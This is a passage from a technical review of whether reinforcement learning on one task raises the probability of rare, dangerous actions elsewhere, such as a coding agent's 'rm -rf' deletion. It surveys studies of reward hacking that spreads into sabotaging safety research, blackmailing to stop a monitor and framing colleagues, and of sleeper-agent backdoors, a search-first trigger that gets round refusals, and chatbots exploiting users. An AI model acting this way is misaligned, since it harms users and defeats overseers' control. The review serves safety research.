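A researcher can track all 43 actions of a Craftax agent throughout training. But a language model chooses among more than 100,000 tokens at every step, so experiments on language models follow only selected outputs. Some compute how likely the model is to write a given text, and others sample thousands of answers and record which ones stop or start appearing. Most train the model on mathematics with rewards that a program can check, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

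### Forced scoring and its limits

In forced scoring, a tester feeds the model the context followed by the whole command, and one pass gives the probability of each token. Scoring a one-in-a-million command takes no more computation than scoring a common one, and comparing scores from before and after an update adds no sampling noise. However, each score covers only one exact string, and even a total over many wordings gives only a lower bound on the probability of a deletion.

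Very small changes also disappear in rounding. Many systems compute logits in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format whose values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. Rounding one such logit can shift a probability by about 6%. Softmax coupling from a single update can change a one-in-a-million probability by less than a millionth of its value, so the tester needs higher precision or checkpoints many updates apart. Top-p sampling can prevent the policy from producing a command that still has a positive score, because it removes the least likely tokens before each draw.

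The hardest limit to get around is that an action's probability depends on the text before it. Agents usually write out their reasoning before they act. Suppose that in one attempt in 10,000 the agent writes that the production database is a disposable copy, and then deletes it half the time. After any other reasoning, it deletes the database with probability $10^{-9}$. The overall probability is then $5\times10^{-5}$, but a tester who scores the command after ordinary reasoning gets $10^{-9}$. Averaging over 1,000 sampled pieces of reasoning doesn't help much, because there is a 90% chance that none of them contains the statement about a disposable copy.

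### One gradient step in ALFWorld

Liu, Wu and colleagues measured transfer directly in ALFWorld, where the agent reads descriptions of a house and carries out chores. They let a language model play and collected pairs of a situation and the action taken there. They then took one gradient step on one pair and compared the probability of the action in another pair before and after. The probability shifted noticeably, and it shifted most when both pairs contained the same action in different situations. This fits the last-layer kernel formula, where one term appears only if the two actions are identical.

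The team attributes the effect to how similar the training samples are to one another. In ALFWorld, each situation differs from the one before by a single new observation, and there are few possible actions. Its samples were much more similar to one another than those from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Coding agents also see long, slowly changing contexts and reuse a small set of commands, so results for them would probably be closer to those for ALFWorld than to those for GSM8K.

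To study whether transfer outweighs penalties over a whole run, which a single step can't show, the team looked at needless repetition, a common mistake in the game. They had successive GRPO checkpoints play, picked out repeated actions, and counted a repetition as highly consistent if the agent made it in five of ten trials. The share of highly consistent repetitions grew during training, even though repetition was more common in failed attempts than in successful ones. They also used another model, DeepSeek V3, to label actions as good or bad. Some bad actions became less likely during training, but some that were already likely became more likely.

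Transfer could explain this, but so could two simpler effects. Each share covers only the repetitions that a checkpoint still makes, so it can grow if training removes the uncertain ones first. GRPO also tends to make policies more deterministic, which would make any remaining habit more consistent.

As part of the remedy, the team adds a classification task in which the agent says in words whether an action was good and earns a reward for a correct answer. An action counts as bad if the same observation comes back later, and as good if it completes the task. Because this rule yields too few examples of good actions, DeepSeek V3 supplies more. The table gives success rates for plain GRPO and for GRPO with both the classification task and the warnings added to later prompts. ScienceWorld is a text game about school science experiments.

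| Model and game | Familiar tasks | New categories of task |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, ALFWorld | 86.7% → 89.8% | 69.7% → 81.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, ScienceWorld | 59.4% → 62.7% | 37.5% → 46.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ALFWorld | 92.3% → 93.4% | 85.1% → 89.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ScienceWorld | 72.4% → 77.3% | 41.4% → 46.1% |

In three of the four rows, the gain was larger on new categories of task. Liu, Wu and colleagues' explanation is that training can't directly penalize bad actions in those categories and affects them only through similar samples. They also used hidden embeddings to estimate how much samples influence each other. With classification, the gap in influence between same-quality and opposite-quality samples was much wider. Better separation may not account for all of the improvement, because DeepSeek V3's labels add information that plain GRPO doesn't use. Training also took about 30%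 longer.

In the supervised stage before reinforcement learning, adding a classifier that gave its judgments in words raised the smaller model's success rate from 61.7% to 63.4%, while adding one with a separate numerical output lowered it to 59.5%. The supervised stage itself mattered far more. Without its 300 demonstrations, the larger model reached only 48.4% on ALFWorld's new categories under plain GRPO, although the demonstrations also taught the game, besides removing mistakes.

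The researchers observed the agent making every mistake studied in these experiments. An agent that repeats itself in five trials out of ten keeps getting penalized for it, which is the self-correction that Liu, Wu and colleagues' model describes. A deletion with a one-in-a-million chance of occurring would be subject to the same transfer but not the penalties.

### Learning from successes alone or failures alone

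GRPO mixes rewards with penalties, which makes it hard to tell how each affects other outputs. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tested the two separately. The models sampled eight answers to each of 7,500 mathematics problems. One version updated only on the right answers, with an advantage of +1, and another only on the wrong ones, with an advantage of −1. Neither subtracted a group mean.

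The table gives the percentage of problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved in one attempt and in at least one of 256 attempts (pass@1 and pass@256).

| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Rewards only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Penalties only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |

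The third row is clear evidence that an output can gain probability even when no update uses it. Right answers became much more common on MATH although training used only wrong ones. However, right answers were already common before this training, when the model got 63% of the test problems right on its first attempt.

Training on rewards alone also raised pass@1, but the model stopped producing some correct answers that it had previously produced only occasionally. Its entropy fell quickly with rewards only and stayed close to its original level with penalties only. Zhu, Xia and colleagues attribute this difference to penalties shifting probability from the penalized token to alternatives that were already fairly likely, though a rare token may get none of it because of the squeezing effect.

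Training on rewards alone becomes the better of the two methods when the goal is to remove a catastrophic output. If it removes rare right answers, it probably removes some rare harmful ones too, while penalties would tend to preserve both. But this remains a guess for an action with a probability of one in a million, because pass@256 mainly detects answers with a probability of at least a few tenths of a per cent.

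Penalties can also bring out abilities that a model shows only under a different prompt. Qwen3-4B has a "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, and a non-thinking mode. Zhu, Xia and colleagues trained it in non-thinking mode. After training with penalties alone, it solved 94.0% of MATH problems at the first attempt, close to the 94.5% it solved in thinking mode before this training. GRPO did about as well, while training on rewards alone brought no improvement.

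Performance declined after hundreds of steps of training with penalties alone. Adding the rewards back at a tenth of their normal weight prevented the decline and gave the best pass@256 on AIME 2025, at 56.7%.

This mixture failed badly on logic puzzles. *Beyond the Sampled Token* used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model on them. The model solved only 3.1% of the puzzles at first, so penalties must have dominated the updates, and its success rate fell to 0.8%. On BBH, a separate collection of reasoning tasks, its success rate fell from 42.4% to 15.4%, and even with 128 attempts per question it fell from 94.2% to 38.8%. Heavy penalties in one set of contexts damaged the model's behaviour in others. Such an update could plausibly undo offline suppression too, although the experiment didn't test that.

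### Which tokens change, and whether rare ones rise

*Beyond the Sampled Token* also tracked the most likely token, the second most likely, and so on through training. Under GRPO, the gap between the top candidate and the others widened. It widened faster with rewards alone. With penalties alone it widened more slowly but still widened, which is consistent with the squeezing effect. However, these are averages by rank, and the token in second place may change after each update.

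The paper's remedy, CaSP, raises the probability of tokens that the policy didn't sample. For a right answer, it shares a small fraction $\alpha$ of the upward push equally among the model's top $N$ candidates. For a wrong answer, it strengthens the penalty only where the sampled token was the top candidate, to avoid squeezing. Over six mathematics benchmarks, CaSP raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average pass@256 from 76.1% under GRPO to 80.5%, and pass@1 from 41.7% to 43.4%.

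In a coding agent, the same method could make a catastrophic deletion more likely. Suppose that after `rm -rf /srv/` the agent writes `cache` 70% of the time, `logs` almost 30%, and `data` with probability $2\times10^{-5}$, which makes `data` the third most likely token. With $\alpha=0.05$ and $N=3$, each reward for deleting the cache or the logs raises the logit of `data` by about $0.017\,\eta A$, whereas plain REINFORCE would lower it by $0.00002\,\eta A$. The increase would shrink toward zero only as the probability of `data` approached 1.7%. CaSP raises only tokens in the top $N$, and only at positions where the model is relatively uncertain, but a position where two harmless folders are both plausible is likely to meet that condition.

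In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B before and after a full run of reinforcement learning. They scored both versions on the same text, which the trained version had written. At each position they calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two versions' next-token distributions, a measure that is zero for identical distributions and at most 0.69. The divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions after training with DAPO, and at more than 98% after SimpleRL, a more constrained recipe based on GRPO. Supervised fine-tuning changed far more positions.

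These few changes accounted for most of the improvement. When the untrained model generated answers with about 4% of the tokens taken from the SimpleRL version, its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 8% to over 25%, matching the trained model. Replacing about 5% of the trained model's tokens with the untrained model's choices removed the gain. Changes were largest on average near the start of an answer, where the first steps set the approach. A small change in an agent's early reasoning could lead it into contexts where a dangerous command is much more likely.

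Training rarely made an unlikely token the most likely one. Meng and colleagues looked at positions with a divergence above 0.1 and checked how likely the trained model's top token had been before training. Under DAPO, over 80% of these tokens had already been among the untrained model's top three, and only about 5% had started with a probability below 1%. Under SimpleRL, almost none had started that low. DAPO lets sampled tokens gain more probability per update than standard clipping does, which made it more common for unlikely tokens to become the top choice.

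This is reassuring about the model's main choices but is weak evidence about one-in-a-million actions. If a token rises from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-3}$ and the others shrink in proportion, the divergence is only 0.0003, about 300 times below the threshold. The token also stays far from the top. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) has a similar problem. It found that over 99% of tokens changed in probability by less than 0.06 per update once performance had levelled off, but a token could go from one in a million to 5% and still be counted in that 99%.

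*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) used a measure better suited to rare tokens. For each token in a sampled answer, the researchers subtracted the log-probability before training from the log-probability after it. The difference shows whether the token became more or less likely, and a tenfold rise counts the same from any starting probability. They then had the untrained model write answers and replaced tokens that training had made much less likely. Replacing about 10% of the tokens matched the trained model's accuracy, while selecting tokens by divergence or entropy required more replacements.

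The largest rises occurred at tokens with low probabilities both before and after training. This is compatible with Meng and colleagues' result, because a token that goes from 0.1% to 2% becomes twenty times as likely but is still far from the top. These tokens probably rose so much because a rare token causes a large update when it is sampled. Removing unlikely tokens from the training samples, even with a mild filter, lowered the final accuracy. However, a model had sampled the tokens that rose, and the explanation based on large updates doesn't apply to a token that is never sampled.

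### Answers that disappear and answers that appear

Sampling many answers to the same question shows which successes training removes or adds. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compares models before and after RLVR on thousands of questions, usually sampling 1,024 to 8,192 answers to each. It studies ProRL most closely, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA trained for unusually long with measures to preserve variety. ProRL's second version failed on 175 questions that the starting model had solved at least once, and solved 48 that the starting model had not. Overall, each of the eight trained models solved fewer questions than its starting model.

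Many of the remaining answers became far more reliable. On hard graph-colouring problems, the first version of ProRL solved 96% at the first attempt, compared with 12% for the starting model, though both solved all of them within 2,048 attempts. On a leg-counting task, ProRL solved 28% at the first attempt and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the starting model solved 40% and ProRL 30%.

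Chance affects which questions count as lost or gained. A model could fail all 8,192 attempts at a question even if its success rate were almost 0.04%. But if training had changed nothing, chance would produce about as many gains as losses, so it doesn't explain the gap between 175 and 48. Lucky guesses are a more serious problem. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and random guessing would almost certainly hit the right one within 8,192 attempts. A model that spreads its guesses widely can therefore appear to solve more problems. ProRL's answers were more concentrated after training, which would have given it fewer lucky guesses.

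The losses outnumber the gains, but the rates are similar. The 48 gains are 5.7% of the 841 questions the starting model had failed on, and the 175 losses are 6.8% of the questions it had solved. Answers too rare to appear in a thousand or more attempts can therefore become common enough to sample. Training rewards right answers to such questions, unlike catastrophic answers, but it can also reward harmless uses of a dangerous command.

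Wu and colleagues also used a form of forced scoring. They took reasoning written by other models and calculated its *perplexity* under ProRL and under ProRL's starting model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a higher value means the model gives the text a lower probability. The table gives the results for reasoning written by Claude Sonnet 4.

| Questions | Before training | After training |
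|---|---|---|
| Solved only before training (AIME 2024) | 1.70 | 2.12 |
| Solved only after training (OlympiadBench) | 1.65 | 1.38 |
| Never solved (AIME 2024) | 8.76 | 14.91 |

The last row comes closest to measuring never-sampled outputs. Neither model had produced a correct answer to these questions, and training lowered the typical probability of each token in the supplied reasoning by 41%. The reasoning became less likely in all six such comparisons, which covered reasoning by two authors and three benchmarks. This supports the view that training makes unsampled outputs less likely. But the texts were in another model's style, so the fall may partly reflect a narrower range of writing styles after training. An average over a long text could also hide a rise in the probability of the one token that matters.

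*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* found a similar fall for answers in the model's own style. During training, learning to solve some problems increasingly lowered the likelihood of correct answers that the starting model had written for other problems, an effect the paper calls *negative interference*. Here transfer between contexts made existing outputs less likely, whereas the case for danger depends on transfer making outputs more likely.

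Transfer can also make new answers appear. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) took problems that the starting model failed to solve in 256 attempts and retried them after each pass through the training data. Some became solvable, including problems in a held-out benchmark, but more problems stopped being solvable, so overall pass@256 did not show the gain. Selecting problems that the model failed exaggerates such gains, since a problem with a true success rate of one in 500 has about a 40% chance of being solved in a second set of 256 attempts even if nothing changes. A separate experiment that avoids this bias restricted the updates to the hardest training problems, which raised pass@256 above the starting model's score on difficult benchmarks.

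The paper that introduced ProRL is more optimistic. According to Wu and colleagues, it argues that losses occur only in specialized areas where the starting model was already well trained, and that RLVR can substantially expand reasoning elsewhere. It shares four authors with *The Invisible Leash*. A commenter on the forum post *Some Interesting Papers on RLVR* (2026) defends the optimistic view, blaming contrary results on too little training and on methods that let variety collapse.

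Wu and colleagues tested ProRL's own models and still found more losses than gains, which weakens that defence, though they also confirmed lasting gains on particular tasks, including one type of graph colouring. Longer training doesn't necessarily help either. When they trained a similar model with DAPO, it had gained 13 OlympiadBench problems and lost 22 by step 30. By step 300, it had gained only 5 and lost 61.

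*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) treats shrinkage and expansion as two stages of one process. In its three-action simulation, training first reinforces an action that is likely but not the best, because the better one seldom appears in groups of two samples. An action that is never sampled would have no rewards of its own to start raising its probability again.

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) predicts that shrinkage will eventually reduce accuracy. One of its theorems implies that training concentrates on fewer and fewer strategies. Another states that answering $N$ varied questions with accuracy $P$ requires a number of usable strategies that grows at least roughly as $N^P$. Accuracy therefore can't stay high while the number of strategies keeps falling, so the theory predicts a collapse, though it allows for occasional runs that escape. If so,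 a developer can't rely on continued training to remove rare harmful strategies while keeping all the useful ones.

### Following a suppressed command

None of these experiments tracked the log-probability of an action that offline training had already made rare. Liu, Wu and colleagues came closest. Their supervised stage reduced mistakes before GRPO began, but they tracked only mistakes that the agent still made.

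A direct test would first train a model offline to avoid a deletion command in production directories. Two copies would then train on-policy on the same tasks, but only one would be rewarded for deletions in disposable folders. Neither copy would visit a production directory during this training. At each checkpoint, researchers would measure the probability, token by token, that each copy assigns to a fixed list of deletion commands in production directories, following the same pieces of reasoning. If a command became more likely only in the copy with rewarded deletions, that would be evidence of upward transfer. If it became less likely in both, the offline suppression would have survived this training, at least for the wordings and contexts on the list.

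## Safety measured before and after reinforcement learning on other tasks

Several teams have run a coarser version of this test. They take a language model that already refuses most harmful requests, train it by reinforcement learning on another task, such as mathematics or web search, and compare its responses to harmful requests before and after training. When the training tasks contain no harmful requests, any change in those responses must come through shared parameters.

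### Mathematics and coding

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, compared six models trained by reinforcement learning with the four Qwen2.5 models they started from. Five were trained on mathematics and one on code, all with rewards a program could check. The team also tested two models that others had made from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct by supervised fine-tuning on worked mathematical reasoning.

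The tests used 1,418 prompts from five sets: 1,000 varied harmful requests (I-BeaverTails), 178 requests for hate speech (I-CoNa), 100 prompts about physical danger (I-PhysicalSafety), 100 harmful questions (Q-Harm) and 40 prompts on divisive topics such as immigration (I-Controversial). One automatic judge scored each answer's harmfulness from 0 to 4, and another classified the answer as harmful or not.

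Cho and colleagues compared each trained model with its starting model on the same prompts. After reinforcement learning, the average score changed by −0.019 (95% confidence interval −0.040 to 0.006) and the share of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points (2.3 to 4.1). After supervised fine-tuning, the average score rose by 0.83 and the share of harmful answers rose by 24.8 points. They conclude that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards preserves safety guardrails.

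The results differ between the models, which the average does not show. The table combines the paper's rates of harmful answers across test sets, weighted by the number of prompts in each. These figures reproduce both published averages.

| Starting model | Training | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RL, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 59.8% | 39.4% |
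| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RL, mathematics (GRPO) | 59.8% | 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RL, mathematics | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RL, code | 14.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RL, mathematics | 14.5% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RL, mathematics | 9.8% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (OpenThinker) | 9.8% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (s1.1) | 9.8% | 44.1% |

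The whole improvement comes from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which already answered most harmful requests before training and so had little safety behaviour to lose. The size of the improvement depends on the judge. On I-BeaverTails, training with REINFORCE++ cut the share of harmful answers from 63% to 38% according to one judge, but the other judge's average harmfulness score only fell from 2.90 to 2.76. The first judge counts an answer as harmful only if it is unambiguous and reasonably detailed, so part of the fall may come from less usable answers instead of more refusals.

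Only the three runs that started from instruction-tuned models resemble offline suppression followed by on-policy training. Harmful answers became more common in all three, by 2.3 percentage points on average. The clearest rise was in the 32-billion-parameter model on I-BeaverTails, from 9.9% to 15.7%, which is nearly four standard errors if we treat the two measurements as independent.

These increases are far smaller than those from supervised fine-tuning of the same model, but the comparison is uneven because the supervised models also learned far more mathematics. They solved 53% and 60% of the AIME 2024 problems, up from 13%, while the model trained by reinforcement learning reached 17%, a gain of one problem out of 30. Its score on MATH500, another mathematics benchmark, rose from 81.6% to 82.2%. When training barely changes how a model does the task it is trained on, little change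 can carry over to other contexts.

### The covariance bound

Cho and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for safety to survive. In their model, every answer follows one of a fixed set of *paths*, such as a way of reasoning. On prompt $x$, path $r$ succeeds at the task with probability $g_x(r)$ and is safe with probability $s_x(r)$, and training changes only how often the policy takes each path. The policy that maximizes success minus $\beta$ times a KL penalty is then

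$$p^*(r\mid x)=\frac{p_{\rm ref}(r\mid x)\,w_x(r)}{\mathbb E_{\rm ref}[w_x]},\qquad w_x(r)=e^{g_x(r)/\beta}.$$

The average safety on that prompt changes by exactly

$$\Delta_x=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\rm ref}(s_x,\,w_x)}{\mathbb E_{\rm ref}[w_x]},$$

which the theorem states as an upper bound on the size of the change. If safety and success are independent under the starting policy, the covariance is zero and safety stays the same.

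Suppose a coding agent takes a careful path 90% of the time and a forceful, unsafe one 10% of the time. The careful path fixes the problem in 50% of cases and the forceful one in 60%. With $\beta=0.1$, the ideal policy takes the forceful path 23% of the time, so safety falls by 13 percentage points. Cho and colleagues list $\beta=0.001$ for their 32-billion-parameter model, and at that value the ideal policy would take the forceful path practically always.

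The paper also derives a worst-case bound on the change in safety, $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where $\chi^2$ measures how far the ideal policy is from the starting one. In the example with $\beta=0.001$, $\chi^2$ is about 9, so the bound is about 3. Safety can't change by more than 1, so the bound is informative only when the favoured paths start with more than half of the probability. Real training stops well short of the ideal policy. This may protect safety in practice, but the theorem doesn't account for it.

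Cho and colleagues argue that the reward for harmful requests outside the training set is zero whatever the model does. All paths then have equal weight, and the formula predicts no change. But the proof solves a separate problem for each prompt, with a separate KL penalty. Training on mathematics includes neither a reward nor a penalty for prompts it never uses, so its objective doesn't depend on what the policy does there. The policy's behavior on those prompts depends instead on shared parameters, through the kernel formula, and the path model has none.

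The measurements confirm that the theory is incomplete. It predicts no change in the rate of harmful answers, but the rate rose by 4 points in one model and fell by 20 in another.

### Search agents

Training a model to use a tool can leave its refusals intact and still affect how it uses the tool. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) trained instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 32 billion parameters to answer factual questions by searching. The reward depended mainly on matching the correct answer. Some models searched a copy of Wikipedia and others searched the web, and they were trained with both PPO and GRPO.

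They then gave the models 871 harmful instructions. Another language model scored how firmly each model refused, how harmless its whole response was, and how harmless each search query was. Scores ran from 0 to 100, with higher scores being safer.

Refusal scores hardly changed after training. When the models searched Wikipedia, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score rose from 91.8 to 92.5 and Llama's from 96.2 to 97.1. With web search, Qwen's score fell from 95.8 to 91.1. The trained models often turned a harmful request into a harmless query, such as one about the legal consequences of a crime.

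Yang and colleagues also tested a simple trigger that made the model begin with a search, before writing any refusal. Qwen's search safety then fell from 72.3 to as low as 22.7, a drop of 68.6%. After the forced search, the trained model often made further harmful searches, each for more detail.

Both scores behind this drop come from the trained model, one without the trigger and one with it, although the abstract presents the drop as a comparison with the instruction-tuned model. With the trigger, the instruction-tuned model scored only 36 to 37, while the trained model averaged about 33 with Wikipedia across the five versions of the trigger. The prompts and triggers behind these figures may not match exactly, so the effect of training is hard to estimate, but it must be much smaller than 68.6%.

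There is still good evidence that training made the searches less safe. Triggered Qwen models scored lower on safety than their starting model at each of the first five searches, and GRPO reduced safety more than PPO did. Over 200 training steps, search safety under the trigger fell as accuracy on ordinary questions rose. Each configuration had only one training run, but safety fell across model families and sizes.

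This probably happens because training rewards search queries that stay close to the question, since those find the answer. When the question is harmful, the same habit produces a harmful query. The model usually refuses before it searches, which hides the change. Similarly, in the earlier example of two commands with the same opening, a low probability at the first tokens could hide a much weaker safeguard at later tokens.

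#### A shift in the hidden states and a penalty against it

Yang and colleagues looked for the change inside the network by averaging its hidden states at the start of harmful searches and, separately, at the start of harmless ones. The difference between the two averages gives a direction from harmless to harmful. By step 200, the trained models' states lay about 2.5 times as far towards the harmful end as those of the instruction-tuned models.

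Adding this direction to the hidden states raised the instruction-tuned Qwen model's search safety under the trigger from 36.1 to 64.5. But the paper defines the direction as pointing from harmless searches to harmful ones, so adding it should have made searches less safe. Either the definition or the reported coefficients probably have the wrong sign.

The remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward during training:

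$$r=r_{\rm task}-\lambda\,\max(0,\ \hat h\cdot\hat d).$$

Here $\hat d$ is the harmful direction and $\hat h$ is the hidden state at the start of a search, both scaled to length one. A frozen copy of the instruction-tuned model computes $\hat h$, and the main experiments used $\lambda=16$. After 200 steps with this penalty, Qwen scored 39.7 under the trigger, compared with 37.0 for the instruction-tuned model, and Llama scored 24.8, compared with 22.5. The penalty restored the starting level, but that level was low. Accuracy on ordinary questions barely fell, and the penalty added 0.3% to the computation per step.

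This worked even though training included no harmful requests. About 10% of Qwen's ordinary queries and 14% of Llama's lay slightly on the harmful side of the direction, which was enough to produce a penalty. Using a random direction instead gave no protection. Training on harmful requests with only the penalty and no task reward failed because the model stopped searching or sent a meaningless placeholder as its query.

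This is encouraging for never-sampled actions because it deliberately uses downward transfer. But developers still need examples of the dangerous behaviour to find the direction, and Yang and colleagues tested the remedy only against the trigger they had used to diagnose the problem.

### Reward hacking and beneficial behaviour

If transfer depends on what training rewards, rewarding bad conduct in one area should make a model behave worse in others, and rewarding good conduct should make it behave better. Anthropic has reported one of these effects and OpenAI the other.

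In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. *Reward hacking* means earning the reward without doing the intended task, for example by making a test program exit before it checks anything. The team gave models information about such hacks, then trained the models on real coding tasks where the hacks were possible. According to *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, the models began to misbehave in other ways at about the same point in training as they learned to hack. For instance, they tried to sabotage safety research, which the coding tasks did not reward.

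Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect at Redwood Research with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They trained it with GRPO on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so the model had to hack to pass, and described the possible hacks in the prompt. They measured misalignment with simulated conversations and two scenarios, in which the model could use blackmail to stop a monitoring system or frame a colleague for a violation. Misalignment rose as the model learned to hack. It didn't rise in runs where the model never learned to hack, and it stayed low when they trained on a version without the loopholes. This links the increase to the rewarded hacks rather than to reinforcement learning on code in general.

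With *inoculation prompting*, where the training prompt states that hacking is acceptable, the model still learned to hack but ended up about as aligned as models that never learned to. One possible explanation is that this training strengthened hacking in contexts that permit it, which have less in common with the test scenarios.

Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the model the same message before reinforcement learning, using about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model adopted this view in direct questions, debates and judgments of its own hacks. Yet after reinforcement learning it scored higher on misalignment (0.37 to 0.55 per run) than the models trained without the documents (0.25 to 0.36). Offline suppression could fail in the same way, since training that produces the intended behaviour in every test may still not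 control how later training generalizes.

The effect doesn't appear everywhere. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tried to replicate it with open models at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). According to the forum post *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, the models consistently hacked but only sometimes became misaligned. Jose and Stastny add that inoculation prompting had no measurable benefit in that replication. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that exploits learned in four flawed training games carried over to other tasks only in limited ways.

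Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tested the opposite case. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with realistic conversations and rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and caution about irreversible harm. They compared this model with one trained on only the usual data, using the same amount of computation. The new model did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations of safety and benefit, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, and the new model did significantly worse on three evaluations.

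Another model was trained only on conversations about health. It improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. On coding tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, its score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Its score on a general misalignment test also improved, from 0.840 to 0.877, but that difference could easily be chance.

When the team kept the conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, none of ten representative evaluations improved significantly, whereas seven did with the original rewards. The gains therefore came from the reward rather than the extra variety in the data. The model also refused more often on the evaluations (23.9% of answers, compared with 13.2%), but it still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the team compared only cases in which neither model refused.

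What a model learns from a penalty can also transfer to other kinds of rules. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on workflows in which breaking a stated rule, such as a limit on paid service calls, earned more reward than following it. Adding a penalty for violations taught the model to respect the limits. On 32 unfamiliar tasks with a different kind of rule, about keeping evidence up to date, the penalized model finished without a violation 89.1% of the time, compared with 53.1% for a model trained only on the task reward.

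### Whether training had sampled the behaviour

These studies are evidence about never-sampled actions only to the extent that the tested behaviour was absent from training. Neither Cho and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues report searching their training samples for harmful content. Assuming it was absent is reasonable for Cho and colleagues' models, because school mathematics problems are unlikely to draw out hate speech. The assumption is less secure for search agents, because some of their ordinary queries already resembled harmful ones in the model's internal representations.

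The health-only experiment excluded a subject but no particular behaviour. Both models also trained on the usual data, which made up 95% of the computation and may have included chances to hack. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, the coding problems gave the model no colleague to frame, but it could have written about harmful aims while it worked. Their loophole-free control shows what caused the misalignment, but not whether any of it appeared in the samples.

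Before training, Shen tested the starting model on nine tasks and found no rule violations in 36 attempts, but violations appeared after training. Thirty-six attempts are too few to rule out a violation rate as high as 8%. At that rate, GRPO would soon sample some violations and reward them, and they could then spread quickly. In one experiment, only a quarter of the training tasks rewarded violations, yet after 128 updates the model committed profitable violations in 97.9% of attempts on one type of task.

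Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) made a similar check on 11 models in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*. They trained chatbots with GRPO to please simulated users, half of whom wanted encouragement for harmful choices or agreement with their politics. At the start of training, three of the Qwen models treated the two groups of users alike. Two of these, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, exploited users much less than smaller models did in a therapy setting. The third, with 4 billion, exploited users little for the first half of the run, but then exploited them more than the smallest models did.

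Safety training limited what the policy sampled. Two 7-billion-parameter models without it became about as exploitative in the therapy setting as the smallest chat models, while safety-trained models of the same size showed little or no exploitation. But neither 100 sampled answers per model before reinforcement learning nor a form of forced scoring predicted which models would become exploitative. Within a family, larger models assigned lower probability to harmful responses beforehand, yet in two of the three settings larger models ended up more exploitative.

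Harm in these settings varies in severity, which may explain why the safeguard failed to prevent it. A slightly too encouraging answer can earn a reward, become common and make a worse answer likely enough for the policy to sample. There are fewer intermediate steps toward deleting a database, though an agent might still move gradually from deleting temporary files to deleting anything in its way.

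A more direct way to keep a behaviour out of training is to filter the data. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports a test of this using supervised fine-tuning on synthetic records of tool use. The training was offline because another model had written the records. The starting Llama model leaked confidential information in 4.6% of trials. Fine-tuning raised this to about 24% with adversarial records, about the same with the filtered version of those records, and 15.5% with records that were harmless from the start. Removing harmful actions from the data therefore doesn't guarantee that their probability stays the same.

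In an older experiment, a behaviour survived because training never brought it out. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues gave language models a *backdoor*: the models misbehaved only when the prompt contained a certain cue. Later safety training, including reinforcement learning, used prompts without the cue and left the backdoor largely in place. UK AISI notes in a research agenda that adversarial training, which involves finding prompts that cause bad behaviour and training against it, made backdoors worse in some cases, and asks whether this holds up in new experiments.

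There were no updates in the cued context, so softmax coupling had no effect there, and good behaviour in other contexts transferred too weakly to help. The same isolation could protect a safeguard if offline suppression taught an agent to distinguish sharply between production directories and other folders.

### Why the results differ

The studies of mathematics and search disagree less than their titles suggest. In both, instruction-tuned models still refused most harmful requests after training, though refusal rates fell modestly in several cases. Yang and colleagues found a larger change only when they tested cases where the model searched, the action that training had rewarded, before any refusal. Cho and colleagues had no comparable test, because solving equations gives a model no new way to carry out a harmful request.

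This fits the one-step experiments in ALFWorld, where updates had the most effect on the same action in another situation. Training can directly reward a coding agent's deletion command, so the search query is a closer comparison than mathematics. Results from mathematics therefore probably understate the risk for such an agent, though nobody has yet made the comparison with the same model and amount of training.

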